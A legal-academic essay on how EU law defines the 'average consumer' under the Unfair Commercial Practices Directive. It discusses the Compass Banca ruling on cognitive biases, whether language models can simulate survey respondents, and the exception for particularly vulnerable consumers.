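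Surveys can favour companies with the money to commission them. *The fairy tale of the average consumer*, which examines 189 Dutch trade mark cases, warns that brand owners can afford expensive surveys to show how distinctive their marks are, and can use the results against competitors. They can also change the facts a survey measures by spending more on advertising. Misleading-advertising cases differ because a brand owner usually gains nothing by proving that its own claim confuses people. But a large company can still commission a survey that a small competitor or a consumer association cannot afford to answer.

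### How the Court has applied the benchmark

Schebesta and Purnhagen examined how the Court uses the concept under the Directive. As of May 2019, they found 28 of its judgments on the Directive that contained the words "average consumer". They set aside fifteen that concerned strict questions of interpretation, such as whether the blacklist is exhaustive, and one in which the Court ultimately did not interpret the Directive. They coded the remaining twelve with MAXQDA, a program for labelling and comparing passages of text. The Court clearly applied the concept in ten. In the other two, it treated the dispute purely as a matter of what information the trader gave, or referred to the general public.

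Researchers have found no clear pattern in how the Court of Justice characterises the average consumer. Beyond the formula "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", the Court reasons from whatever seems relevant to the product. In a case about mobile phone cards that came with paid services already switched on, it doubted that the average buyer would know about the services or have the technical ability to turn them off. In a case about television subscriptions, it considered packages so varied and complicated that they were likely to confuse people. The only assumption it made consistently was that price normally matters to the average consumer's decision.

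In several judgments the Court named the average consumer but decided by asking whether the information was adequate. In the phone card case, it held that customers could not have freely chosen services whose existence and cost the seller had not disclosed. Schebesta and Purnhagen describe this as a flight into "perceived objectivity". A judge can assess whether a price is present and legible without knowing how anyone reacts to it, so much of the apparent psychology in these cases may have little effect on the outcome. A statistical reading fits even less well with another case, in which the Court held that a cable company's wrong answer to a single customer could be a misleading practice, although there was no wider audience whose reactions could be measured.

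The Court always left the final application to the national court, but its guidance ranged from almost nothing to a nearly complete answer. In a dispute over Carrefour's price comparisons, it told the French court that the advertising was "highly likely" to mislead if it compared Carrefour's largest shops with competitors' smaller ones without making this clear. It left a dispute over computers sold with pre-installed software largely open.

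Schebesta and Purnhagen propose dividing the work differently between the Court and national courts. They argue that whether a type of practice misleads the average consumer is a question about the meaning of EU law, which the Court should answer for everyone. In their view, national courts should decide how a typical consumer would react in particular circumstances. The distinction would help traders who use the same sales technique across Europe, although a technique's effect often depends on details like type size. The study's twelve judgments are also too few to show a trend, and it predates the Compass Banca ruling.

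### The case for a norm and the case for realism

Supporters of a normative standard rely partly on proportionality. If a court bans the streaming offer, it takes away a promotion that 70% of subscribers understood. Realists reply that the service could keep the offer and print the €15 in the same large type as the €1, which would cost little. This reply is good for a web page but weaker for packaging that a manufacturer has designed for many countries, the kind of case in which the Court developed its standard.

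Another argument for a norm is that traders can predict its application more easily. A trader can compare a page with a standard of care before publishing it, but may not know what share of readers will misunderstand it. But large online sellers can test pages on thousands of visitors, and may know more about their customers' mistakes than any court. The Court's decisions also follow no clear pattern, which weakens the claim that its norm is predictable. Traders could rely on a norm only if it had more detailed rules, of the kind that Schebesta and Purnhagen want from the Court.

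The remaining argument is that consumers are responsible for their own decisions. Advocate General Verica Trstenjak, whom Duivenvoorde quotes, expected the consumer to be "capable of recognising the potential risk of certain commercial practices" and to act rationally. This is partly fair, because people who read bear part of the cost of protecting those who don't. But reasonable care has to be judged across everything a person buys, and although one line takes only seconds to read, reading every line of every contract would take up much of a person's life.

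The main argument for realism is that a standard most people fail to meet protects few people, because those who meet it need little help and the rest get none. The legal scholar Jan Trzaskowski, whom Duivenvoorde also cites, explains how the formula produces this result. If the real average consumer is not reasonably observant, a court has to imagine someone who is, which raises the standard above the real average. One reply is that a demanding standard still helps careless buyers indirectly, because traders must put correct information where a careful person would find it, though this helps only buyers who eventually look for it.

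A more serious difficulty for realists is that facts about behaviour do not determine how many misled buyers are too many. Similarly, according to course material on German law from the Universität Greifswald (2025), consumers' abilities differ so widely that the law has to choose what level of understanding to assume for misleading advertising and what ability to resist for aggressive selling. Austria's 25% threshold is such a choice, even though a court applies it to survey data.

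A normative standard does not have to be high. Senftleben (2026), in *Trade Mark Law, AI, Sustainability*, argues that trade mark law should rely less on empirical consumer analysis so that courts can openly weigh competing public interests, including sustainability and consumers' autonomy. A court could use the same freedom to expect less of buyers. The most defensible view is therefore that the average consumer is a norm about how much care buyers should take. To apply it sensibly, judges need to know how much effort that care requires and what buyers who exercise it still misunderstand.

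### Language models as simulated consumers

Surveys are slow and expensive, so lawyers have begun to ask whether language models could replace the people surveyed. Researchers have tested this mainly on the "reasonable person", a standard American courts use to judge carelessness and interpret contracts. It is related to the average consumer.

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three human-subject experiments with language models in place of the people, collecting about 10,000 simulated judgments. Each judgment came from a separate session with no memory of the others, so a model could not compare two versions of a story and guess what the experimenter wanted. In some sessions, Arbel told the model to play a person with a specified age, income, education and political leaning.

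The experiment closest to consumer law concerned a customer who was promised "no fee", orally and on a flyer, and then found a $2.99 charge on every payment, authorised only in the fine print. The original researchers had asked lay people and legally trained people how far the customer had consented, how fair the fee was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Both groups rated the likelihood of enforcement highest and fairness lowest. All eight models produced the same order, but because the two groups shared it, this does not show which group the models were imitating. Five models' scores were closer to those of the lay people and three models' to those of the legally trained people, a split compatible with chance.

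In another experiment, people judged whether someone had been careless in not taking a precaution. On a 21-point scale, they rated the person about 5 points more careless if most others took the precaution, but only about 1 point more careless if it was cheap relative to the harm. For models with assigned personas, both effects were larger, at 9.7 and 4.4 points, and what others did again mattered more. In the third experiment, on lies told to a buyer, the models again matched the direction of people's judgments, but their answers indicated much less consent overall.

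This limits how courts could use the method. A model that roughly doubles one effect and quadruples another may identify what confuses people, but an Austrian court could not use it to determine whether 20% or 30% of them are confused. The original experiments had also appeared in print by 2021, so the models might have learned some of the results from their training text, and using separate sessions does not prevent that.

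*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compares 26 models with 500 people recruited online. Each of its 25 questions calls for a number, such as how many weeks a buyer may reasonably take to return a product ordered online. About half of the people gave a figure they considered reasonable, and the rest gave one they considered ideal. Each model answered every question twenty times and was told not to explain its reasoning.

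The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but their distribution differed significantly from the human one on 23 of the 25 questions. Their answers tended to give buyers slightly less time for returns than people's answers did, and to allow higher interest rates on loans. On the question of how far a used car's odometer could reasonably differ from its true mileage, a randomly chosen model answer was larger than a randomly chosen human one about 82% of the time. Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, over 44 or university-educated, though these differences were modest.

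The models' answers varied far less than people's did. Most models answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. This is a particular problem for percentage thresholds, which depend on how much people differ. If nearly every simulated subscriber reads the streaming offer the same way, the simulation will show that almost nobody or almost everybody is misled, when the true figure is 30%.

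Market researchers report better results on a different task, predicting which products people will like. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) describes a method in which models answer in words and software converts the answers into ratings. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the method achieved 90% of the highest correlation with human answers that could be expected, across 57 consumer surveys. However, this task does not require predicting what people will misunderstand. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) found that none of four language models predicted individuals' answers about social attitudes and cultural values better than the best conventional statistical method.

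Practitioners' proposals are correspondingly modest. Thomson Reuters' *Synthetic Surveys as Early Stage Analytical Tools for Survey Work in Litigation* (2026) suggests using simulated respondents for preliminary work, as far as research supports their reliability. Arbel suggests that a judge could consult the models like a dictionary, to check an intuition about ordinary people, but would have to give reasons for departing from the answer. If simulated subscribers tended to overlook the €15, that might justify commissioning a proper survey. Even if the simulation were perfect, the judge would still have to decide whether subscribers should have read the line.

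## When a bias or a misleading practice counts as distorting a choice

After deciding how much care to expect of buyers, a court still has to decide whether the seller's conduct would change what a careful buyer does. The Directive's term for such a change is a material distortion of economic behaviour. Cognitive biases, systematic and predictable departures from sound judgement, make such a distortion harder to recognise, because a buyer can have all the facts and still choose differently when the same offer is worded differently. Until 2024 the Court had not ruled in general terms on whether a reasonably circumspect consumer could have such biases.

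### What a distortion consists of

Article 2(e) of the Directive defines material distortion as using a commercial practice "to appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" and thereby causing a transactional decision "that he would not have taken otherwise". A court therefore has to find that the practice impaired this ability and that the impairment changed the consumer's decision.

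Distortion, unlike ordinary persuasion, impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A shop that cuts the price of its kettles from €60 to €45 changes what many people decide, but they can judge the offer as well as before. They can't do so if the shop hides the delivery charge. As Emiliou points out, the definition protects the consumer's ability, or potential, to make an informed decision. An authority does not have to show that the consumer would actually have made one if the trader had behaved properly.

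To test whether a practice changed the decision, the court compares what the average consumer would do when faced with the trader's actual offer and with the same offer without the objectionable feature. A practice can distort a decision without making it a bad one. Someone tricked into a subscription may come to enjoy it, but they would not otherwise have signed up. Even a dishonest trick does not count as distortion if it would leave the average consumer's decisions unchanged.

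The causal link between a misleading practice and a consumer's choice matters when a trader does two things at once. If a shop cuts the price of a kettle and also makes its returns policy hard to find, sales may rise only because of the lower price.

The result can depend on what the court compares the offer with. When a trader lies, the natural comparison is the same offer with the truth in place of the lie. A layout has no such obvious substitute, because every offer needs a layout of some kind. Suppose a countdown clock on the kettle page applies only to free delivery. It may hurry many more shoppers than a page with no clock would, but few more than the same clock with a clear label. The definition does not specify which comparison is right.

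The average consumer is imaginary, so nobody can observe what that consumer would decide with and without a given practice. The Directive therefore covers practices that are likely to distort behaviour as well as those that do. Data on real buyers are only evidence of what the average consumer would probably have done.

The rules on misleading and aggressive practices use the same counterfactual test. The CJEU explained in *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024) that these rules specify how the general clause applies to particular kinds of practice.

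### A missing laptop and a highlighted price

The Court's 2013 judgment in *Trento Sviluppo* concerned an Italian supermarket promotion that included a laptop. A customer went to a branch in Trento to buy one but found it was unavailable. According to Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, the judgment established that false or misleading information can be banned only if it is also likely to cause the consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

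A practice can meet this requirement without leading to a purchase. The Court held in the same case that transactional decisions include those directly related to a purchase, such as the decision to enter the shop. An advertisement for an unavailable laptop can therefore distort the behaviour of people who come in for it and leave without buying anything.

In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), by contrast, the seller disclosed both parts of the price of its television subscriptions but displayed the monthly charge much more prominently than a second charge due every six months. For example, a subscription that costs €15 a month plus €48 every six months really costs €23 a month, but someone who notices only the larger print will compare it with competitors' subscriptions as if it cost €15. The Court held that emphasising one part of a price can be misleading if it gives the average consumer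 the wrong impression that the price is attractive and is likely to affect a transactional decision.

In *Canal Digital*, the Court came close to accepting that the average consumer has a bias, since a person who gave equal weight to every figure on the page would have added the two charges together. The Court did not describe the case in those terms.

### The loans and the insurance

The Italian dispute between the lender Compass Banca and the competition authority raised the question of bias directly. Between January 2015 and July 2018, Compass Banca offered personal loans together with insurance against events not necessarily connected with the loan. Borrowers could take the loan without the insurance. But some of the insured events, such as a decline in the borrower's health, could make repayment harder, so a borrower might easily suppose that the two products belonged together.

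The authority opened an investigation on 13 September 2018. To avoid a fine, Compass Banca offered to let every customer cancel the insurance unconditionally, without affecting the loan, and recover the unused premiums. The authority also wanted seven days to pass between the signing of the two contracts. Compass Banca refused, arguing that the delay was disproportionate and that not all its competitors would have to observe it. In March 2019 it proposed instead to contact customers seven days after they had signed, ask whether they wanted to keep the insurance, and pay the premium for those seven days itself.

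The authority rejected this proposal on 2 April 2019. According to the CJEU judgment, the authority found an infringement and imposed the fine of €4.7 million on 27 November 2019. The Advocate General's Opinion dates the infringement decision to 2 April, apparently because it merges the two decisions.

The parties disagreed about the facts as well as the law. The authority found that Compass Banca had failed to tell customers that the insurance was optional, and stressed that people who apply for loans typically need money quickly. Compass Banca maintained that it had told them and had given them the relevant documents before they signed. It also complained that the authority had condemned the joint sale itself, without evidence that the company had carried it out aggressively, and so had left the company to prove its innocence.

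Italy's Council of State asked the Court to choose between two models of the buyer, or to combine them. The first was *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of neoclassical economics. Emiliou describes him as someone who actively gathers information, processes it rationally, foresees the consequences of each option and picks the one that benefits him most. The second was a person with bounded rationality, who makes decisions with limited information.

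The choice matters for framing, which means presenting the same facts in a way that changes what people choose. *Homo economicus* would work out that the loan and the insurance were separate, however the lender presented them. If the average consumer were like that, an authority could hardly ever show that an offer's presentation had distorted a decision.

### Emiliou's argument

Emiliou concluded from five premises that the average consumer is not necessarily *homo economicus*, a term that appears in neither the Directive nor the Court's earlier decisions.

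1. Recital 18 makes the concept flexible by leaving room for national courts' judgement, so they can consider how complex a product is, what people can be expected to know about it, and how likely they are to be biased. A court might assume less rationality for products that people tend to buy compulsively or under emotional stress.
2. The recital refers to a "typical consumer" and a "typical reaction". A court has to work out what such a person would do, which is not always what a rational person would do.
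3. "Reasonably" does not mean "perfectly" or even "particularly". Its purpose is to stop courts from protecting people who take so little care that protecting them would be disproportionate. The Commission's guidance excludes only the "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer", which Emiliou calls "quite a low minimum threshold".
4. The legislature wanted a high level of protection, and would not have adopted the Directive if it had thought that consumers always act rationally. Words like "deceive", "influence" and "apply pressure" imply that traders can manipulate people.
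5. The Directive's emphasis on informed decisions does not imply that people with the right information will use it rationally. The Court had once held that a trader may satisfy the requirement of fairness "particularly if correct information is provided to consumers", in a case about computers with pre-installed software. Emiliou took this to mean that correct information is one relevant circumstance among others.

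Compass Banca objected that the Directive has a separate rule for particularly vulnerable groups, so the average consumer must be someone who can always act rationally. Emiliou replied that giving some people extra protection does not mean everyone else is invulnerable.

That reply is convincing, but the fourth premise is weak. Perfectly rational people would also want a law against lying, because sound reasoning from false information can lead to wrong conclusions. The Directive's existence shows at most that the legislature did not think consumers know everything. The second premise is the strongest because it concerns how people respond to an offer, although recital 18 defines the average consumer as reasonably observant and circumspect.

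Emiliou concluded that a court may treat the average consumer as rational in some situations, and in others as someone who does not obtain the relevant information or cannot process it rationally. The Opinion gives examples of factors that might matter, such as complexity and financial pressure, but no rule for telling the two kinds of situation apart.

### The Court's narrower answer

The CJEU used the term *homo economicus* only to restate the Italian question, which it then reformulated as whether the definition of the average consumer must also take account of constraints such as cognitive biases. It kept the established formula and added that the standard does not correspond to people who are less or more circumspect. It accepted the "more realistic" considerations that Emiliou had called for, but only if they are compatible with recital 18.

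It then explained that a "well-informed" consumer's general knowledge does not include facts about the particular transaction, because Article 7 makes the trader responsible for supplying the important ones. A trader who leaves them out can therefore distort even a well-informed consumer's behaviour. Borrowers may know that insurance is usually a separate product, but only the lender can tell them whether they must buy this policy to get this loan.

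The requirement to be "observant and circumspect" does not rule out biases either. But a court can take a bias into account only if the evidence establishes that it is likely to affect a reasonably observant and circumspect person strongly enough to alter that person's behaviour materially. The Court supported this with earlier judgments that had allowed for limited attention or understanding, such as *Lloyd* and *Canal Digital*. Commentators had usually treated these cases as deviations from the standard, according to the blog post *Who is the average consumer?*, but the Court now used them as evidence of what the standard had always meant.

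The main limit is in paragraph 57, which requires more than a risk that the practice will trigger a bias. It must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice is capable of affecting the consent of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person so much that it materially distorts their behaviour.

The Court's answer is narrower than Emiliou's. Suppose research shows that many people agree to extra products at the end of long paperwork. Under Emiliou's approach, a judge could conclude from the complexity of loan contracts and the needs of borrowers that the average borrower has bounded rationality, and then give particular weight to how the lender presented the insurance. Under the Court's approach, the average borrower remains a reasonably careful person. The authority would have to show that the effect extends to such people, that it is strong enough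 to change their decision, and that this lender's way of selling was capable of producing it.

The Court's answer rules out a trader's argument that a circumspect person by definition resists biases, which would mean the authority could never prove its case. The argument also misunderstands biases, which Hinrichs and De Hert, following the behavioural economics literature, describe as predictable errors that even competent people routinely make. Reasonable care prevents only some errors. A borrower who reads both contracts carefully may find nothing that makes the loan conditional on the insurance, and still sign both for fear that refusing one will delay the other.

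The Court did not specify what evidence is necessary. The test is not statistical, so it does not formally require a survey or experiment. Paragraph 57 also does not require proof that actual customers decided differently. Hinrichs and De Hert state the condition a little more strictly, saying that one must ascertain that behaviour "is materially distorted", but the Directive's general clause also covers likely distortion. Emiliou thought it clear that the burden of proof lies with the authority, not the trader. The Court did not answer that question because it had already rejected the idea that such sales are unfair in all circumstances.

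### Why the joint sale was not in itself aggressive

The Council of State also asked whether a practice is inherently aggressive if the framing of information makes an optional product look compulsory. The Court used "framing" as a name for the practice of presenting the loan and insurance offers together in a way that might give borrowers this impression.

The exhaustive blacklist in Annex I includes neither framing nor the joint sale of loans and insurance, so an authority has to examine each trader's conduct.

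The Court then considered whether the practice could be aggressive merely because the lender made both offers at once and left no time between the signatures. Framing alone is not harassment or coercion in the ordinary sense of those words. It is also not undue influence, which requires pressure, because offering two products together "does not, as such, imply the existence of acts of pressure", even if it is likely to create a framing bias.

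Emiliou takes an example of pressure from an earlier case about a Polish telephone company. If a courier brings a contract to the customer's door and insists on a signature, warning that any delay will mean worse terms, the practice may become aggressive. A lender could do something similar by telling a borrower who hesitates over the insurance that the loan offer might not be available tomorrow.

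Emiliou would have made it easier to find undue influence. In the Opinion, a trader can exert such influence through the way it frames an offer, or by reminding the borrower that illness might prevent repayment, which could amount to exploiting a misfortune. The Court treated the framing mainly as a possible source of deception. Article 6 covers practices that mislead the average consumer about the need for a service, even without any pressure. A trader who presents two separate products together may have to provide extra information to make clear that they are not linked.

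This distinction mattered to Compass Banca because the authority had classified its conduct as aggressive. If a borrower wrongly believes that the insurance is compulsory, a clear sentence from the lender may correct the mistake. A borrower who knows that it is optional but feels unable to refuse needs something else, such as time away from the lender. The Court left the Italian judges to decide whether either description fitted the facts. They had to consider the borrowers' need for money, the complexity of the contracts, the simultaneous offers, the short time for accepting them, and Compass Banca's claim that it had explained everything properly.

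### When an authority may order a delay

A seven-day gap between signing the loan and insurance contracts would let borrowers receive the loan, or at least secure it, before deciding about the insurance. The CJEU distinguished between imposing such a gap as a general rule and imposing it on a particular trader to end an unfair practice.

An authority cannot impose a cooling-off period on lenders in general, as a precaution, unless national legislation expressly requires one or empowers the authority to do so. The Directive lets member states adopt stricter rules for financial services, but the Court held that they must do so in specific, precise and clear terms, so an authority cannot rely merely on the fact that Italy could have passed such a law.

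An authority that has examined an individual trader's conduct and found it unfair may order a reasonable cooling-off period, but only if no equally effective measure would restrict the trader less. Emiliou had accepted the seven-day gap without this condition. The Court added it to protect the freedom to provide services and the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. *Who is the average consumer?* asks why the Court did not also weigh consumer protection, which the Charter also mentions. EU insurance law does not prevent such an order either. It requires only that customers be able to buy the main product separately (case summary in IPPT's *CJEU*, 2025).

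Compass Banca's proposal shows how hard it can be to compare remedies. Contacting customers after seven days would have restricted the lender less than making it wait between the two signatures. Whether it would have worked as well depends on why borrowers were buying the insurance. If they misunderstood the offer, a call that explained it and let them cancel might have worked about as well as a delay. If they signed because they were anxious to get the loan, the call, like a delay, would have let them decide after that anxiety had passed. But they would already have had a policy, and some would probably have kept it simply because they had signed for it, whereas a borrower who does nothing during a gap between the signatures has no insurance.

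To choose a remedy, an authority therefore has to establish what error consumers made as well as its effect. If it has established only that the joint presentation increased insurance sales, it cannot tell which of the two measures would be sufficient.

### How much the judgment changed

Some readers may think the judgment changed nothing, because the Court kept the formula from the egg case and could cite a series of its own decisions in which the average consumer made mistakes. *Who is the average consumer?* also observes that the Court had never described the average consumer as *homo economicus*.

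Others see it as a victory for behavioural economics. Hinrichs and De Hert consider the explicit recognition of biases new. Earlier judgments such as *Lloyd*, on shoe brands, and *Teekanne*, on fruit tea, had allowed for imperfect attention in trade mark and food law, but had not addressed biases in general. Hinrichs and De Hert nevertheless call the change "a very cautious adaptation". *Balancing rationality and reality*, published by GALA, an international alliance of advertising lawyers, similarly concludes that the judgment does not revolutionise consumer protection but prepares the way for closer scrutiny of marketing.

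A more sceptical reading is that the standard of proof is too high for the recognition to matter. Hinrichs and De Hert find the threshold "rather high" and expect courts in different member states to disagree about when an authority has met it. *Who is the average consumer?* also considers the threshold high, but welcomes the Court's attention to circumstances other than biases, such as the borrower's need for money. It argues that choices depend on people's social situation as well as their mental limits, and that judges ultimately have to decide how much protection consumers should have.

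In principle, the threshold is no higher than in *Trento Sviluppo*. The Court refused to infer a changed decision from a false statement in that case, and from a bias in *Compass Banca*. The evidence needed is likely to differ. A judge can assume from ordinary experience that people care about a price or about whether a laptop is in stock. How much the order or timing of two offers affects a careful person is less obvious, so an authority that relies on a bias will often need research on that kind of sale.

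The judgment still removes a defence. Compass Banca had argued that the risk of cognitive influence was irrelevant to whether a practice was aggressive, and that the average consumer could always act rationally. A trader can no longer dismiss evidence of bias on those grounds and has to dispute what it proves. The change is limited, because the Court probably kept the same standard and only widened the evidence that can show a breach of it.

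Later Italian decisions show little sign of a larger shift. According to a digest on Giustizia Amministrativa, the website of Italy's administrative courts, the Council of State held in judgment no. 5901 of 8 July 2025 that framing is not in itself an aggressive practice. This is probably the court's final decision in the Compass Banca case. The principle repeats the Court of Justice's answer and does not by itself determine whether the fine was justified, since the lender could still have put pressure on borrowers in other ways.

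A more recent Italian case shows how an authority can challenge a true but misleading statement without relying on a bias. Consiglio di Stato (2026), a judgment of the same court dated 21 October, concerned advertising for two devices for consuming nicotine sticks, the Glo Hyper X2 and Glo Hyper Air. The competition authority had fined British American Tobacco's Italian company €6 million and Amazon €1 million for failing to make clear that using the devices carried health risks and that they were not for minors. Amazon's site described the device as "nicotine-free", which was true as long as it contained no stick.

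The regional court in Lazio had rejected British American Tobacco's challenge in July 2025. It held that the description was misleading, though not false, because it led consumers to believe that using the device posed no risk to their health, when its only use was for consuming nicotine sticks. The regional court's reasons, as reported by the Consiglio di Stato, do not mention cognitive bias. A judge can tell without psychological research what "nicotine-free" suggests to a careful buyer, so authorities that can base a case on the meaning of words have little reason to take on the burden of also proving a bias.

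## The exception for particularly vulnerable groups

After *Compass Banca*, a court can accept that careful buyers have biases, but the benchmark is still a careful buyer. This benchmark does little to protect people who cannot be that careful, for example because of illness or old age. Article 5(3) of the Directive protects some of them by having the court judge a practice by its effect on the average member of a vulnerable group.

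The Commission's original proposal did not include this exception. Duivenvoorde (2013) recounts in *The Protection of Vulnerable Consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* that the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, feared the law would lose its protective character because of the average consumer benchmark. The European Parliament shared this concern, and the legislature added the exception.

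### English courses sold at the door

The Court had made allowance for weaker buyers long before the Directive. R. Buet managed a French company whose representatives sold English-language teaching material in people's homes, and these sales brought in 90% of its turnover. French law prohibited doorstep selling of educational material, and a Paris court sentenced Buet to a fine and imprisonment. Buet appealed, arguing that the ban restricted the sale in France of products from other member states.

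In *Buet* (Case 382/87, 1989), the Court of Justice agreed that the French ban on selling educational material door to door hindered imports but held that consumer protection justified it. A right to cancel is normally enough to protect people who buy rashly at their front door. But people who buy educational material are often "behind with their education" and trying to catch up, which makes them "particularly vulnerable" to a salesman who promises better job prospects. The French legislature had acted after numerous complaints, for example about out-of-date courses. The Court added that a bad course can do more lasting harm than losing the money, because it can spoil the buyer's chances of further training.

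*Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (Ondrejová, 2025) lists the case under consumers who know no foreign languages. The company sold language courses, but the Court's reasoning concerned people with little education and would apply equally to a bookkeeping course.

The French ban covered a product and a way of selling it, so nobody had to establish whether a particular customer was behind with their education. It also applied to sales to highly educated people. The Court accepted this even though it said only that the buyers "often" belonged to the weaker group. Article 5(3) is more demanding because it requires a court to identify the group and connect the effect of the practice to it.

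### The conditions one by one

The practice must be likely to materially distort the group's economic behaviour, and "materially distort" has the same meaning here as in the rest of the Directive. This requirement excludes practices that have only trivial effects or that upset people without changing what they buy. The trader does not need to have targeted the group.

Under Article 5(3), the distortion must affect "only" the vulnerable group. On a strict reading, the exception fails if the practice also affects anyone outside that group. Duivenvoorde points out that if a practice misled both elderly people and people with a mental disability, neither group would be protected, because neither would be the only one affected. He therefore considers it more likely that "only" merely separates Article 5(3) from the ordinary test, by excluding practices that would distort the average consumer's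 behaviour anyway and so need no exception.

The group must also be "clearly identifiable". This excludes scattered individuals who have only their having fallen for the same advertisement in common. The Directive does not specify who must be able to identify the group, and Ondrejová points out that most groups have vague boundaries. Nobody can say exactly when old age begins, for example. The condition is still necessary, because a court cannot work out how the average member of a group would react without knowing who belongs to it.

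The group must be vulnerable to the particular practice or product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Using a wheelchair, for example, does not make anyone easier to mislead about a mortgage. Duivenvoorde even doubts that the exception is needed for false claims about wheelchair access at a holiday resort. Such claims matter mainly to wheelchair users, who can assess them as well as anyone else.

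Lawyers disagree about whether other causes count. The European Commission's *UCPD Guidance* (2016) treats the list as open because recital 19 introduces similar characteristics with the words "such as", and its 2021 replacement still calls the causes "indicative only". Ondrejová replies that guidance cannot change the law. Article 5(3) contains no "such as", and national courts may not add grounds to a fully harmonised directive. On this view, financial distress and unemployment do not count if the person otherwise meets the ordinary standard. However, Ondrejová later lists unemployed people among those who may qualify as credulous, so the closed list may exclude fewer people than it appears to.

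The exception applies only if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect, whether or not it did. The European Commission describes this condition as an element of proportionality. Its example is an online game with cartoon characters that adults also play, where the test is whether the trader could have expected the game to appeal to children in particular. The condition also excludes extreme misunderstandings, so a manufacturer is not responsible if a few people believe that all Yorkshire pudding comes from Yorkshire.

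If the case meets these conditions, the average member of the group replaces the average consumer as the benchmark. A practice that confuses only the frailest tenth of elderly customers therefore remains lawful. The court must still find deception, pressure or a breach of the general clause, so an honest toy advertisement does not become unlawful just because children find it hard to resist.

Finally, Article 5(3) preserves the "common and legitimate" practice of making exaggerated statements or statements not meant literally. Without this proviso, advertisers could hardly call a breakfast cereal the best in the world, because some young children might believe them. But vulnerable people may be less able to recognise an exaggeration, so the proviso would defeat much of the rule if it depended only on the advertiser's intention. Ondrejová reports that the Czech Supreme Administrative Court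 has held that the permissible degree of exaggeration depends on the age of the people addressed and their ability to detect it. The European Commission takes a similar view of an advertisement suggesting that a mobile phone loyalty plan makes it easy to find and keep friends. Teenagers are likely to interpret this more literally than adults, and a court may be able to take that into account.

### How the two benchmarks can disagree

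Suppose that 100,000 people buy a phone contract on a website, and 8% of them belong to a vulnerable group, say people over 80. The page misleads 60% of this group and 1% of everyone else into a purchase they would not otherwise have made. These figures are invented.

| | Buyers | Misled | Share misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable group | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 92,000 | 920 | 1% |
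| All buyers | 100,000 | 5,720 | 5.7% |

Under the average consumer test, the page is almost certainly lawful. The overall share misled is 5.7%, far below a majority and below the Austrian threshold of a quarter. A judge who ignored percentages would probably reach the same result, because nearly everyone outside the group understands the page. The same page is unfair under Article 5(3), because the typical member of the group is misled.

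Because the group is small, its difficulties barely show in the overall figure. At the same error rates, people over 80 would have to make up about 41% of buyers before the page misled a quarter of all buyers, and about 83% before it misled half.

The outcome also depends on how the disputed word "only" is read. The 920 people outside the group are about 16% of those misled. If "only" means that the practice must affect nobody else, the exception does not apply and the page is lawful. On the looser reading, these 920 people do not prevent the exception from applying.

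The definition of the group matters just as much. Suppose the authority instead chooses everyone over 70, which adds 8,000 people in their seventies, 1% of whom are misled by the page. The page then misleads 4,880 of the 16,000 people in the group, or 30.5%. A court that required a majority would now find the page lawful, even though no buyer had behaved differently.

Whichever benchmark the court uses, its order applies to the page everyone sees. The 94,280 buyers who were not misled lose little if the website has to add a clear sentence, but lose more if the court prohibits the offer.

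### Other rules that protect weaker buyers

Under the target-group rule in Article 5(2)(b), the benchmark is the average member of the targeted group, whether or not that group is vulnerable. The European Commission reports that in a Swedish case about advertising that implied a link between a company's nappies and allergies, the Market Court took the average consumer to be a parent of small children with no special knowledge of allergies. The rule can presumably also raise the benchmark. For example, an advertiser in a magazine for amateur astronomers can assume that readers know something about telescopes.

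The target-group rule is easier to use because it depends on whom the trader addresses. It does not require a cause of vulnerability, a foreseeable effect, or proof that other people are unaffected. Duivenvoorde concludes that Article 5(3) adds something only when the trader did not target the group, and finds it difficult to give a clear example of this. Official explanations sometimes merge the two rules. The Czech National Bank's *Unfair commercial practices* describes the stricter assessment as one for practices "specifically aimed" at vulnerable people, although Article 5(3) also covers practices that reach them as part of a wider public.

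Several entries in the blacklist protect particular people without any benchmark. Entry 28 prohibits advertisements that directly urge children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it. An advertisement that tells children to ask their parents for a toy robot is unlawful even if no child obeys, but the entry does not cover one that only shows the robot and its price. Entry 17 prohibits false claims that a product can cure illnesses, and entry 12 prohibits materially inaccurate claims about the risk to a family's safety if it does not buy the product. The vulnerable-group rule is more useful for claims that the blacklist does not prohibit, such as a vague suggestion that a food supplement helps people with cancer.

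Under Article 9(c), a court deciding whether a trader has used harassment, coercion or undue influence must consider whether the trader exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The trader must have been aware of the misfortune or circumstance, whereas under Article 5(3) it is enough that the effect was reasonably foreseeable. However, Article 9(c) does not require anyone to identify a vulnerable group. The average consumer formally remains the benchmark, but because the court must consider the facts of the case, it can ask how a reasonably careful person would respond to such pressure in those circumstances.

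### Three hard cases

If a broadcaster shows a toy advertisement between children's programmes, the advertisement is directed at children, and the benchmark is the average child in the audience. The benchmark is less clear if the advertisement runs during a talent show that whole families watch. The Directive does not specify whether an advertisement is "directed" at children if it reaches everyone but appeals mainly to children. Ondrejová raises the same problem with advertisements that use cartoon characters to sell chocolate, which many adults also like.

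If the target-group rule does not apply, Article 5(3) probably does. Children are an identifiable group, age is a listed cause of vulnerability, and a toy company can foresee that children will believe things their parents will not. Article 5(3) is harder to apply if the parents pay, because it requires a distortion of the group's own economic behaviour. A child may wrongly think the robot can fly, but the parent who buys it may know that it cannot. Entry 28 avoids this problem by expressly covering appeals to children to persuade their parents, but only if the appeal is direct.

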